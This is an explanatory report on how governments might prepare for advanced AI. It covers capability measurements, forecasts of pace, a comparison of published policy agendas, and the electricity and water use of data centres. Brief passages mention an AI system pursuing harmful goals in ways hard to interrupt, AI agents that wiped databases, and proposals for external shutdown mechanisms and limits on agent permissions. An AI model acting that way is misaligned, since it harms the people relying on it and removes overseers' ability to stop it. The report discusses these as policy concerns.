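# What a government agenda to prepare for advanced AI should include

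## What does it mean for a government to prepare for advanced AI?

For a government, preparing for advanced AI means acting beforehand so that its society can prevent, absorb or respond to the effects. "Advanced AI" means general-purpose systems that match or exceed skilled people at much intellectual work, and the stronger systems that many researchers expect to follow. A small number of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable models. Governments, research institutes, legislators and some of those companies have proposed lists of measures covering the environment, work and income, public participation, safeguards on the developers, and the state's own ability to respond when something goes wrong.

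People also disagree about whether companies should keep building stronger models at all. Whether a government can start preparing before that dispute is settled depends partly on what preparing involves and partly on how much time there is.

### What AI systems can do in late 2026

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of task that a model can finish on its own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives software tasks to models and to people, and times the people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines a model's "50% time horizon" as the time people take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of solving. In January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. Cotra had guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but decided within two months that this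 was too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. By Cotra's account, it had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025.

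These numbers are rough. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long people would need for them. Fithian, who reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, adds that equal steps on the chart are not equal steps in ability, because going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) use the rest of the title to warn that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

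A one-week horizon also does not mean that a model can do a week of somebody's job. Developers improve models by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in code and mathematics, and models are weaker elsewhere. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six leading models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

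AI has improved rapidly at hacking, a field where success is easy to check. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a deliberately planted way in. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was monitoring the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A monitored network would be harder to break into, but many organisations do not monitor theirs closely.

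AI also writes most of the code at some of the companies that make it. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI's share of approved code at the company rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. The second measure is more important to watch, because a person can still direct all the code that AI writes.

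### The disagreement over pace

On 10 November 2026, two groups published very different expectations. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026). This means AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also sees a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

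METR estimates that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it allowed more than one reading. Forecasts also shift. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

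Such short forecasts rest on a feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe. AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. Whether the loop speeds up or fades depends on *r*, the returns to research effort. When *r* is below 1, advances get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress fades. At exactly 1 the pace holds, and above 1 it accelerates. Central estimates from three subfields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Those conditions are far from certain. The limited data suggest that the loop would fail if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

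Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they doubt that society will change as fast, because people and organisations change slowly. In their example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Kapoor and Narayanan had made this argument at length in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). They noted that electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, since factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. They also noted that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use amounted to only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are now more than two years old and are poor evidence about the present, so the history of electrification supports the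 argument better.

Some newer evidence also favours the slower view. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths extrapolated from METR's measure are 33 times longer than those OpenAI records internally and 41 times longer than Google's.

To some extent, the two camps are describing different places. Lifland and colleagues forecast what happens inside an AI company, while Kapoor and colleagues have hospitals, law firms and ministries in mind. Both could be right, which would be awkward for a government. Clinical trials, procurement committees and similar constraints hold back hospitals but hardly hold back criminals, so harmful uses could spread well before useful ones.

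### Preventing, limiting, recovering and adapting

Preparing for advanced AI involves four jobs that are often treated as one in public discussion. Suppose a criminal group uses AI to defraud an agency that pays unemployment benefit. Its AI agents file tens of thousands of claims in stolen names, using forged payslips and cloned voices for the telephone check, and redirect some real claimants' payments.

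*Preventing* the harm means stopping the false claims before they succeed. The agency could check earnings against tax records instead of accepting an uploaded payslip, and AI developers could block accounts that produce forged documents in bulk.

*Limiting* the fraud means assuming that some false claims will get through, and reducing how much money is lost and how many people are affected. The agency might hold any payment to a bank account that a claimant changed in the past few days, and authorize a named official to halt a payment run, even at night or on a Sunday.

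*Recovering* means putting right what went wrong, and it ends once that is done. Real claimants who missed a payment need their money within days, the agency has to clear false debts from their records, and somebody must work through the backlog.

*Adapting* has no end point, because it responds to a permanent change. If anyone can clone a voice for pennies, a voice on the phone is no longer evidence of identity. An agency that recovers without adapting will have to recover again the following spring, so it needs another way to verify whom it is paying, and offices for people who cannot use that method online.

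Different people do the four jobs, and the jobs can conflict. A strict identity check keeps out some honest claimants as well as thieves, and a three-day hold that barely affects one household leaves another without food. Many of the published lists include resilience, the capacity to withstand harm, recover and adapt whatever the source, which roughly covers the last three jobs. Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected part of the defence against AI risks.

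### Why governments start before the evidence is complete

Passing a law, recruiting people who can test a model and replacing an agency's payment system can each take years, while the measurements of AI described above changed greatly in months. Chan and colleagues conclude that governments must prepare in advance and activate those preparations as evidence comes in, since ordinary policymaking could not keep up with a sudden acceleration. In *Planning and Preparedness*, researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, similarly conclude that the tools and plans for crises in general have to exist long before they happen. Physical measures need the most lead time. Chan and colleagues observe that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture, distribute and inject a vaccine.

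Starting early has a drawback, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can steer it easily but cannot foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, firms and households depend on the technology, and changing course is slow and expensive. The European Union faced the first half of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, when it drafted its AI Act. The Commission proposed the law in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and organised it around particular uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Legislators then had to add rules for general-purpose models during negotiations, and the act came into force only in August 2024.

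Waiting can be the better choice. After the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators brought in new curbs on trading, such as circuit breakers. *AI as Normal Technology* offers this as a model for regulating new uses of AI as they arise. But waiting did little harm in that case, because prices had largely recovered by the end of the afternoon and regulators could study a complete record of what had happened. If a harm spreads or cannot be undone, rules made afterwards come too late to prevent the damage.

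One way to ease the dilemma is to base the timing of each kind of measure on the evidence most relevant to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), recommends basing security measures on what models can do and workforce measures on what happens in the labour market. It also recommends that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. One example is an AI system completing a software project of several weeks by itself, which was still some way off when the study was written in early 2026. If the doubling time that Faisal reports holds, a one-week horizon would become a two-week horizon in less than four months.

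### Continue, slow or stop

Proposals for the future of AI development fall into three groups.

*Continuing* means letting frontier developers keep training more capable models at the pace they choose. Governments may still regulate how developers test, secure and release those models.

*Slowing* AI development means lengthening the time between one generation of models and the next, while a *pause* is a temporary halt to training more capable models. Under either policy, development continues or later resumes.

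To *stop* is to halt such training with no date for resuming, usually by law or treaty. Existing models could stay in use unless the law or treaty also covered them.

The forecasters and the sceptics also disagree about how governments should prepare. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan argued in 2025 that drastic interventions would do harm if AI proves to be a normal technology.

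A government might still want to prepare without choosing among the three policies. The fraud in the example is possible with models already on sale, so the benefits agency has the same work to do under all three, at least at first. The head of that agency has no say over what OpenAI trains next, but can change the rules on redirected payments this month. The timing of advanced AI is also uncertain. According to Sarma and colleagues, prediction markets and models of computing trends pointed to the 2030s for human-level AI, while a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Changing how a survey frames its question can move the answer by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues note that military planners draw up plans even while they disagree about how likely a war is.

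The same authors concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, events may overtake much of this preparation. Sarma and colleagues take this as a reason to hurry, but a supporter of a pause can take it as a reason to delay AI development first, so that there is time to prepare.

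## What do existing preparedness agendas contain?

Between December 2025 and December 2026, think tanks, AI companies and expert groups published several agendas for preparing governments for advanced AI. They overlap less than one might expect, mainly because they respond to different concerns.

Negele, Juijn and colleagues wrote *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025) for RAND's European arm and the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. The World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence, an expert group, published the briefing paper *Timelines and Policy Preparedness* in May 2026.

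Two agendas are aimed at the US government. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) offers six policy options from a forum of about 80 participants that the federation held in the US Capitol in September 2025. Mahmood (2026) wrote *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump.

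Companies have also published agendas. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), covers five policy areas. Microsoft published *AI Safety Can't Wait* on 8 December 2026. The Partnership on AI's *Six AI Governance Priorities for 2026* comes from a committee with members from Apple, Google, Microsoft and civil-society groups.

| Author | Date | Aim | Main measures | What is missing |
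|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negele and colleagues | December 2025 | Let Europe benefit from AGI without depending on foreign powers | One independent report, within six months, on the economy, institutions and international stability | The measures themselves; environmental harm; a role for ordinary residents |
| Federation of American Scientists | January 2026 | Reduce the risk of an AI-related security catastrophe | Warning signs, government testing, war games, information from developers, a coordination hub, work with allies | Jobs; environment; public participation |
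| Partnership on AI | For 2026 | Close the gap between what AI can do and what anyone can oversee | Oversight of AI agents, public reporting, shared international rules, trustworthy information, workforce skills, clearer national AI strategies | Emergency planning; limits on the most powerful models |
| Mahmood | March 2026 | Help the US government keep up with AI and win the "AI race" | Hiring experts, buying and using AI faster, offices that track where AI is heading | Jobs outside government; environment; public participation |
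| World Economic Forum | May 2026 | Stop uncertainty about dates from delaying action | Scenario planning, "no-regrets" actions, evidence-based governance | Environment and public participation, neither of which its summary mentions |
| Amodei | June 2026 | Bring policy up to the speed of AI | Mandatory model testing, support for jobs and incomes, faster drug approval, limits on state power, an alliance of democracies | Environment, apart from electricity prices; a way for the public to take part |
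| Microsoft | December 2026 | Prevent misuse and keep people in control of AI | Testing before release, legal limits, customer checks, controls on agents, incident response, international cooperation | Jobs, environment and public participation, none of which its executive summary covers |

### What the authors fear, and who would gain

Participants in the Capitol forum feared three kinds of catastrophe: that AI would help people without scientific training build biological weapons, that a system might pursue harmful goals in ways that would be hard to interrupt, and that governments might enter a conflict unintentionally. The Federation of American Scientists describes two ways such a conflict could start. A state might take dangerous steps to secure the technology or hold back a rival, or it might use AI in a cyber operation that the other side misreads.

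The six options follow from those fears. One is a government-wide hub for AI risk, modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which would pool intelligence and plan responses without directing AI development. Another is a secure channel through which companies could report incidents without fear of "unclear or punitive responses". Security agencies would also get a better view into the companies. Participants named economic risks, but none of the six options deals with employment. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which funded the forum, called for a pause in AI development, but a pause is not among the options.

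Mahmood worries instead that the US government will fall so far behind the private sector that it cannot do its part in the AI race. Most of the agenda therefore consists of detailed proposals for the government's own staffing and purchasing. The maximum federal salary is about $250,600, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earns over $500,000. One proposal is a "Tech Force Reserve", whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year and keep their private jobs. Congress could give the Pentagon $100 million to try this. The reserve might well attract people who would never take a full-time government post, but it could put AI companies' employees inside a department that buys from those companies. Vendors would also gain from faster purchasing.

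In Europe, the main fear is dependence on foreign AI. Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe has around 5% of the world's AI computing power and that its best models are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They expect that Europe, on its present course, may have to choose between relying deeply on foreign systems and losing economic and strategic weight. Even so, they recommend only that the president of the European Commission order a report. They argue that a government that spends hundreds of billions of euros on data centres could waste the money if the technology changes direction, and that Europe may not have time for a second attempt. They add that AGI would affect so many areas of policy that separate plans could work against one another.

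Negele and colleagues model their proposal on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which is also the best argument against it. By their own account, only 43 of the report's 383 recommendations were fully in place a year later. They reply that it still changed how European institutions discuss and measure competitiveness. That is a modest result if AGI could arrive in the 2030s or sooner, and the EU could start on cheap measures, such as hiring people who can test models, while a team writes the new report. The experts on that team would benefit most directly, since Negele and colleagues suggest paying them perhaps several times the normal EU scale. They also want the team to include specialists from frontier AI companies, which would improve the technical work and give those companies an early chance to make their case.

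Amodei starts from the problem that AI advances faster than government acts. AI models could barely program four years before the essay, and Congress can take that long to pass one law. This agenda is the broadest because so many dangers follow from that mismatch. Amodei compares frontier models to airliners and wants government to block or reverse the release of any that fail safety tests. Anthropic has turned this idea into a proposed testing law. Other measures would protect citizens from their own government, including a ban on fully autonomous weapons within the country and an end to government purchases of personal data for mass analysis. Anyone facing government action would also have a right to advice from an AI at least as capable as the government's.

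The international proposals are more combative. Democracies would share advanced chips with one another and deny them to adversaries, so The Decoder, in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, describes the essay as presenting AI as a strategic weapon. Anthropic stands to gain from several of Amodei's proposals, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors and a right to AI advice would create demand for the kind of product it sells. However, Amodei also suggests that taxes on "relevant companies", presumably including Anthropic, could pay for a universal basic income.

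Microsoft wants controls on AI at many points because it worries that nobody is in charge. Its president, Brad Smith, wrote that the technology industry had built "a system that no one within it controls", according to Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can't be trusted to police themselves*. Under Microsoft's proposals, governments would test the most advanced models before release, and cloud providers would check who is renting large amounts of computing power. Each AI agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner and permissions limited to its task. The riskiest systems would also have a shutdown mechanism outside the model. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says 'AI is slipping beyond our control', seeks a safety law*, adds that officials would have the power to halt frontier releases by mid-2027, and that companies could not develop AI built to break encryption.

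Microsoft sells cloud computing, security software and tools for managing AI agents, so it could sell much of what it proposes. It would also have to pay for customer checks, but a small cloud provider would find them harder to afford. These interests do not make the proposals wrong, but a government should ask people who do not sell such products whether controls outside the model need to be so elaborate.

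The companies differ most on pace. Giella reports that Amodei has gone further than Smith by calling for slower development, a mandatory waiting period before certain AI deployments, and outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees. OpenAI is more cautious than Anthropic about letting government block a model. Microsoft would limit AI that does AI research by itself, with stricter rules as the systems become more autonomous and capable.

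The World Economic Forum council argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive has become a reason to delay action, so its paper mostly offers a way to plan under uncertainty. A companion paper from July suggests using advances in hacking as evidence, since they may reveal what frontier models can do before the standard tests show it. The AI Security Institute's results on simulated company networks give that idea some support. Government testing bodies would do much of this work, and Akiko Murakami, one of the council's two chairs, runs Japan's.

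The Partnership on AI committee is concerned with ordinary failures, such as AI therapists working without safeguards and AI agents that have wiped entire databases. It proposes common documents for describing AI systems and asks governments to recognise one another's audits. International companies would save money if one audit counted in several countries. Regulators in smaller countries might also gain, since they could rely on tests done elsewhere that they cannot afford to run themselves.

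In Britain, the Institute for Government's *Five ways the government needs to be ready for AI disruption* (December 2026) presents the problem as disruption that Andy Burnham's government must get through. The government had just experienced such disruption. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, reports that Burnham confirmed a cyberattack, probably carried out with AI tools, on the Department for Work and Pensions, which handles benefits and pensions and had a budget of about £320 billion in 2025–26. Burnham proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department and set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification, and greater benefits with fewer risks. He did not commit to new laws. The review gives officials a specific task, but the principles have no law or budget behind them, so departments can carry on as before.

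### One shared demand, with several purposes

The most common request is for more people in government who understand the most capable models. The Federation of American Scientists, Mahmood and Microsoft all ask for this expertise, and Negele and colleagues want their report to consider whether the EU should build a unit like Britain's AI Security Institute. These groups have different politics and interests, so their agreement is some evidence that governments need this expertise.

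The proposals differ in how they would use this expertise. In Mahmood's example, a small office that tracked the growth in computing power could have predicted the AI industry's energy shortage years earlier, and the government could then have removed regulations sooner. The forum's participants wanted early warning of dangerous capabilities. Microsoft wants test results to help decide which models may proceed and under what safeguards. The same engineers could do all three jobs, but the government would still have to decide whether to use their findings to speed AI up or hold it back.

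### Are the plans for society only gestures?

The sharpest criticism of such agendas comes from Weyl, Evans and White in *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, published in *Noema* about a month after Amodei's essay. They say that people in AI have detailed plans for building more capable systems and aligning them with human values, but offer "little more than a gesture" towards the institutions that must absorb those systems, and they name Amodei's essay as an example. Even a perfectly aligned system, they argue, can do serious harm if the courts, labour markets and democracies around it are not ready. They call the missing work "reverse alignment", meaning the redesign of institutions and skills so that societies can use AI safely and share the benefits.

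None of the agendas in the table is a plan for building AI, so we can use them to test only the second half of the complaint. That half is unfair to Amodei on work and civil liberties. *Policy on the AI Exponential* includes specific measures, such as insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. A separate framework that Anthropic published alongside it recommends different responses for unemployment of roughly 5%, 10% and an unprecedented level. The essay's proposal to close a legal loophole on the sale of personal data is also substantial.

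In other areas, the complaint is largely right. For schools, the Partnership on AI suggests bringing educators, companies and others together to work out what children will need to learn. Negele and colleagues ask how Europe can keep its democratic checks and balances if citizens' labour matters less to the economy, but leave the answer to the future report. Microsoft has a part on "societal resilience", by which it mostly means repairing software faster, protecting critical infrastructure and screening orders for genetic material. These measures are useful work for security engineers, but would give a head teacher or a judge little to act on.

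Agendas tend to give the most detail on their authors' areas of work. Mahmood, who writes about the federal workforce, gives salary caps and names the relevant hiring powers, while Microsoft specifies the permissions of a software agent. The critics Weyl and White work at Microsoft Research, where Weyl helps lead a group on technology for democracy and other social systems, and many of their remedies are technical. They propose digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing who they are. They also want AI companies to pay for training data through bodies like those that collect royalties for musicians. These bodies could set prices using the companies' records of which data improve a model.

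Weyl and colleagues describe what can go wrong with such systems. India's digital identity and payment network gave hundreds of millions of people access to financial services. But people the system failed to recognise could lose food rations or a pension, and they were disproportionately from low-caste, tribal and migrant communities. Such systems need a staffed and funded office where people can appeal, and agendas that cover only the technology leave out this cost.

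### Missing: the environment and the public

The security and industry agendas largely leave out environmental protection, although several discuss energy. Mahmood treats the shortage of electricity as a problem that deregulation can relieve. Negele and colleagues ask where Europe should build data centres to get cheap and reliable power, but not how these would affect water supplies or emissions. Amodei says that AI companies should absorb any rise in electricity prices that their data centres cause, and that Anthropic has already pledged to do so. That would protect households from higher bills, but it would not by itself stop data centres from polluting.

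The public is also largely missing from these agendas. Negele and colleagues want to involve trade unions and civil society in the European report, and Amodei calls for "a direct societal conversation" about the economy, but neither explains how an ordinary resident could influence a decision. The Partnership on AI does ask for public participation and a study of environmental trade-offs, but it gives each a single bullet point under the last of its six headings, which concerns national control over AI. These subjects may be included because the committee had civil-society groups on it.

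Some of these gaps have reasonable explanations. A forum on national security and global risks need not discuss cooling water, and many countries already have planning and pollution laws that apply to data centres. Microsoft says its framework does not address every risk. But if a government adopts one specialist's list as its whole plan, people who live beside a data centre or lose work to AI may have no one representing them in the process.

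Some critics of the industry in the US Congress start with data centres. Their bill, the Data Center Moratorium Act, would halt the construction of new ones until protections for workers, consumers and the environment are in place. The bill treats objections to data centres as a reason for policy in their own right, but environmental protection is only one of its conditions, and a single bill cannot show what such legislators generally put first. Amodei sees public hostility to data centres as largely "a symbol or outlet" for wider economic anxiety, but gives no evidence for this. If he is right, better support for workers should ease much of the opposition, but it will not change the minds of people who mainly object to the noise, the water use or the power lines.

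## What should environmental protection cover?

Residents object to the noise, water use and power lines of data centres, which are the local effects of a supply chain that begins in mines and chip factories. Every stage causes pollution, often in a different country from the people who use the AI, so rules on data centres can address only some of the pollution.

### From the chip factory to the power plant

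Factories make AI chips by etching circuits into discs of silicon, which takes a lot of electricity and very pure water. They also use fluorinated gases, which trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide if they escape. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so little of this pollution counts towards the national totals of the countries that buy them.

Data-centre operators pack the chips into racks. In 2027, a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, published in April 2026. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Fans and pumps carry the heat away, and many cooling systems get rid of it by evaporating water. Neighbours can sometimes hear the fans day and night. The site, its substation and its power lines take up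 land, and its diesel backup generators emit soot and nitrogen oxides whenever staff test them.

AI chips also age fast. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026) contrasts them with the optical fibre that telephone companies laid during the internet boom, which stayed useful for years after many of the companies had failed. Operators replace AI chips with more efficient ones much sooner, and the old chips eventually become electronic waste.

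The chain ends at the power plants. Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (2026) reports the IEA's view that American data centres may get 60% of their power from gas, while China turns to coal. Much of the damage may therefore happen hundreds of kilometres from the data centre, outside the authority of the council that approved it.

### How much electricity data centres use

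Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. The IEA expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world's electricity. That is slightly more than Japan uses today, according to the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* overview.

The central forecast has barely changed since 2025, when it was 945 TWh, but the range around it is wide. The agency's 2025 scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 TWh. The highest would be about 4.4% of world demand, according to PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*. In 2026 the IEA lowered its high scenario for the next few years because developers cannot build fast enough, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. The IEA also thinks demand could be higher still after 2030, once factories have caught up with orders for chips and grid equipment.

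AI accounts for a growing share of data centres' electricity use. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IEA* briefing gives the agency's forecast that AI-focused data centres will use 465 TWh in 2030, about half the total. The IEA expects their use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which implies they used roughly 155 TWh in 2025, just under a third of that year's total. These estimates cover only AI-focused data centres, and ordinary ones also run some AI, so nobody has an exact figure for AI itself.

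In its April report, the IEA projects that data-centre emissions will double to about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, only about 2% of emissions from the world's power sector. In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, it projects a 70% increase by 2030 (reported in Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

Data centres' demand for electricity is more concentrated than world averages suggest. In Ireland, their share of electricity use rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024, and Marciniak cites the Irish regulator's projection of 31% by 2034, based on contracts already signed. In the United States, data centres are on course to cause almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. Even a country with plenty of power overall can be unable to deliver it where a developer wants to build.

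### What one large site uses

Suppose a data centre with a capacity of 1 gigawatt (GW), or a million kilowatts, runs at 80% of capacity on average. The largest one under construction may be about twice that size, since the IEA compares its electricity use to that of 2 million households, and a 100-megawatt site's to that of 100,000.

The site uses about 7.0 TWh a year (1 GW × 0.8 × 8,760 hours). On a grid that emits 350 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour (kWh), this causes about 2.45 million tonnes of emissions a year, roughly as much as half a million American cars. The 350-gram figure is realistic, since the IEA's estimates imply an average of about 360 grams for data centres worldwide in 2025. If cooling takes one litre of water per kWh, the site uses about 7 billion litres a year, enough for the homes of some 137,000 people at 140 litres a day each.

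The result depends heavily on where the electricity comes from. The emission rates below are round, typical values.

| Source of electricity | Grams of CO₂ per kWh | Million tonnes of CO₂ a year |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly nuclear, hydro or wind | 50 | 0.35 |
| Mixed grid | 350 | 2.45 |
| Efficient gas plant | 400 | 2.8 |
| Small gas turbines on site | 550 | 3.9 |
| Mostly coal | 900 | 6.3 |

Water use varies as much. A system that evaporates a lot of water in a hot, dry place might need two litres per kWh, or 14 billion litres a year. One that recirculates its water and cools it with outside air might need a tenth of a litre per kWh, or 0.7 billion litres a year. But air cooling usually takes more electricity. If it raised the site's electricity use by 10%, it would save over 6 billion litres of water and add about 245,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide on the mixed grid, so a water regulator and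 a climate regulator could reasonably want different cooling systems for the same building.

Power plants use water too. A coal or nuclear plant with cooling towers typically evaporates around 2.5 litres per kWh, which would be 17.5 billion litres for this site, while wind turbines use almost none. A developer can therefore truthfully say that a data centre uses hardly any water, even if generating its electricity uses a great deal.

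### Reporting and efficiency

A duty to report is the cheapest rule, since operators already meter the power and water they pay for. Since 2024, the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive has required operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year how much energy and water they use, how much of their power is renewable, and how much waste heat they reuse. The European Commission publishes totals but keeps each site's figures confidential, so a town council cannot use the database to check on a nearby site. Texas penalises failures to comply with its water-reporting rules, according to *Data Centers*, a weekly briefing on regulation (Urbano, 2026).

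Grid planners need figures from technology companies, although reporting alone does not cut pollution. The IEA wants these companies to disclose more, partly because many of them request larger grid connections than they use at first. A utility that plans for the full amount of every request may build power lines that nobody needs.

Efficiency standards usually limit power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the total electricity a site uses divided by the part that reaches the computers. Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of 2023 set a maximum PUE of 1.2 for data centres that open from July 2026 and gave each two years to reach it, so the first results are not due until 2028.

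If the 1-gigawatt site has a PUE of 1.4, about 5.0 of its 7.0 TWh reach the computers. At a PUE of 1.2, it could do the same computing with 6.0 TWh and emit about 350,000 tonnes less on the mixed grid. That saving is worthwhile, but PUE does not measure chip efficiency, and a site can improve its PUE by evaporating more water. A standard should therefore also limit water use, at least in dry regions.

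### Clean power and the cost of the grid

Kauf (2026) points out in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, that technology companies buy more renewable power than any other corporate customers. But a contract with an existing wind farm mostly changes who gets credit for its power. Ireland's regulator went further in a 2025 decision, requiring new data centres to develop additional renewable supply. They must also provide generation or storage equal to the maximum power they ask to draw from the grid. Grid operators must consider whether the local network is already congested.

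These requirements address different problems. Matching capacity helps prevent power cuts during a cold, still week, but it could come from gas turbines, so a country that copied only this requirement could end up with a more reliable grid and more pollution. Additional renewables cut emissions over the year, though not necessarily in the hours when the data centre needs power most. Ireland's policy is too new for its effects to have been measured.

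Somebody also has to pay for the substations, power lines and plants that new demand requires. A large, steady customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs if the grid has spare capacity, but it can raise them if capacity is short. Charging data centres the current cost of service may not be enough to protect other customers. Marciniak recounts a study for the legislature of Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. The study found that data centres were already paying their full share, but it estimated that the construction needed for future demand, along with higher energy prices, could still add $14 to $37 to a typical household's monthly bill.

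Ohio took a stricter approach in July 2025, when its utility regulator ordered AEP Ohio, a large power company, to charge new data centres for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether they use it or not. The order did not ban anything, but requests to connect then fell from about 30 GW to 13 GW, the clearest measured effect of any of these rules. Many of those requests were probably speculative, since a developer with firm plans has less to fear from such a charge.

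New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, similarly wants developers of the largest sites to contribute to grid upgrades, and the state is reconsidering their tax incentives, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*.

Data centres can also reduce the need for new construction by using less power at busy times. The IEA suggests offering faster grid connections to those that agree to do so. Texas made some flexibility compulsory in 2025, when Senate Bill 6 let its grid operator cut off new users of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency. Batteries help data centres cope with such cuts, and the IEA expects them to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

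### Water, gas turbines and location

Water permits have already changed the design of at least one data centre. In February 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly annulled the approval of a Google data centre in Cerrillos, Santiago, and ordered the assessment to take account of how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said a new proposal would use air cooling. Because another cooling system was available, the court could rule as it did without ruling out a data centre altogether. Permits work best when officials can ask for such changes before construction starts, and when they base their assessments on a future dry year rather than past averages.

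On-site gas turbines are a newer problem. Developers who would wait years for a grid connection increasingly plan to generate their own power, and Kauf estimates that 47 GW of such projects are planned in the United States. Much of this capacity may never be built. The IEA's satellite tracking suggests work has begun on about a fifth of the projects, and the agency expects 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030. Turbines are scarce, and a site that relies on them has to install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, in case some fail or demand jumps.

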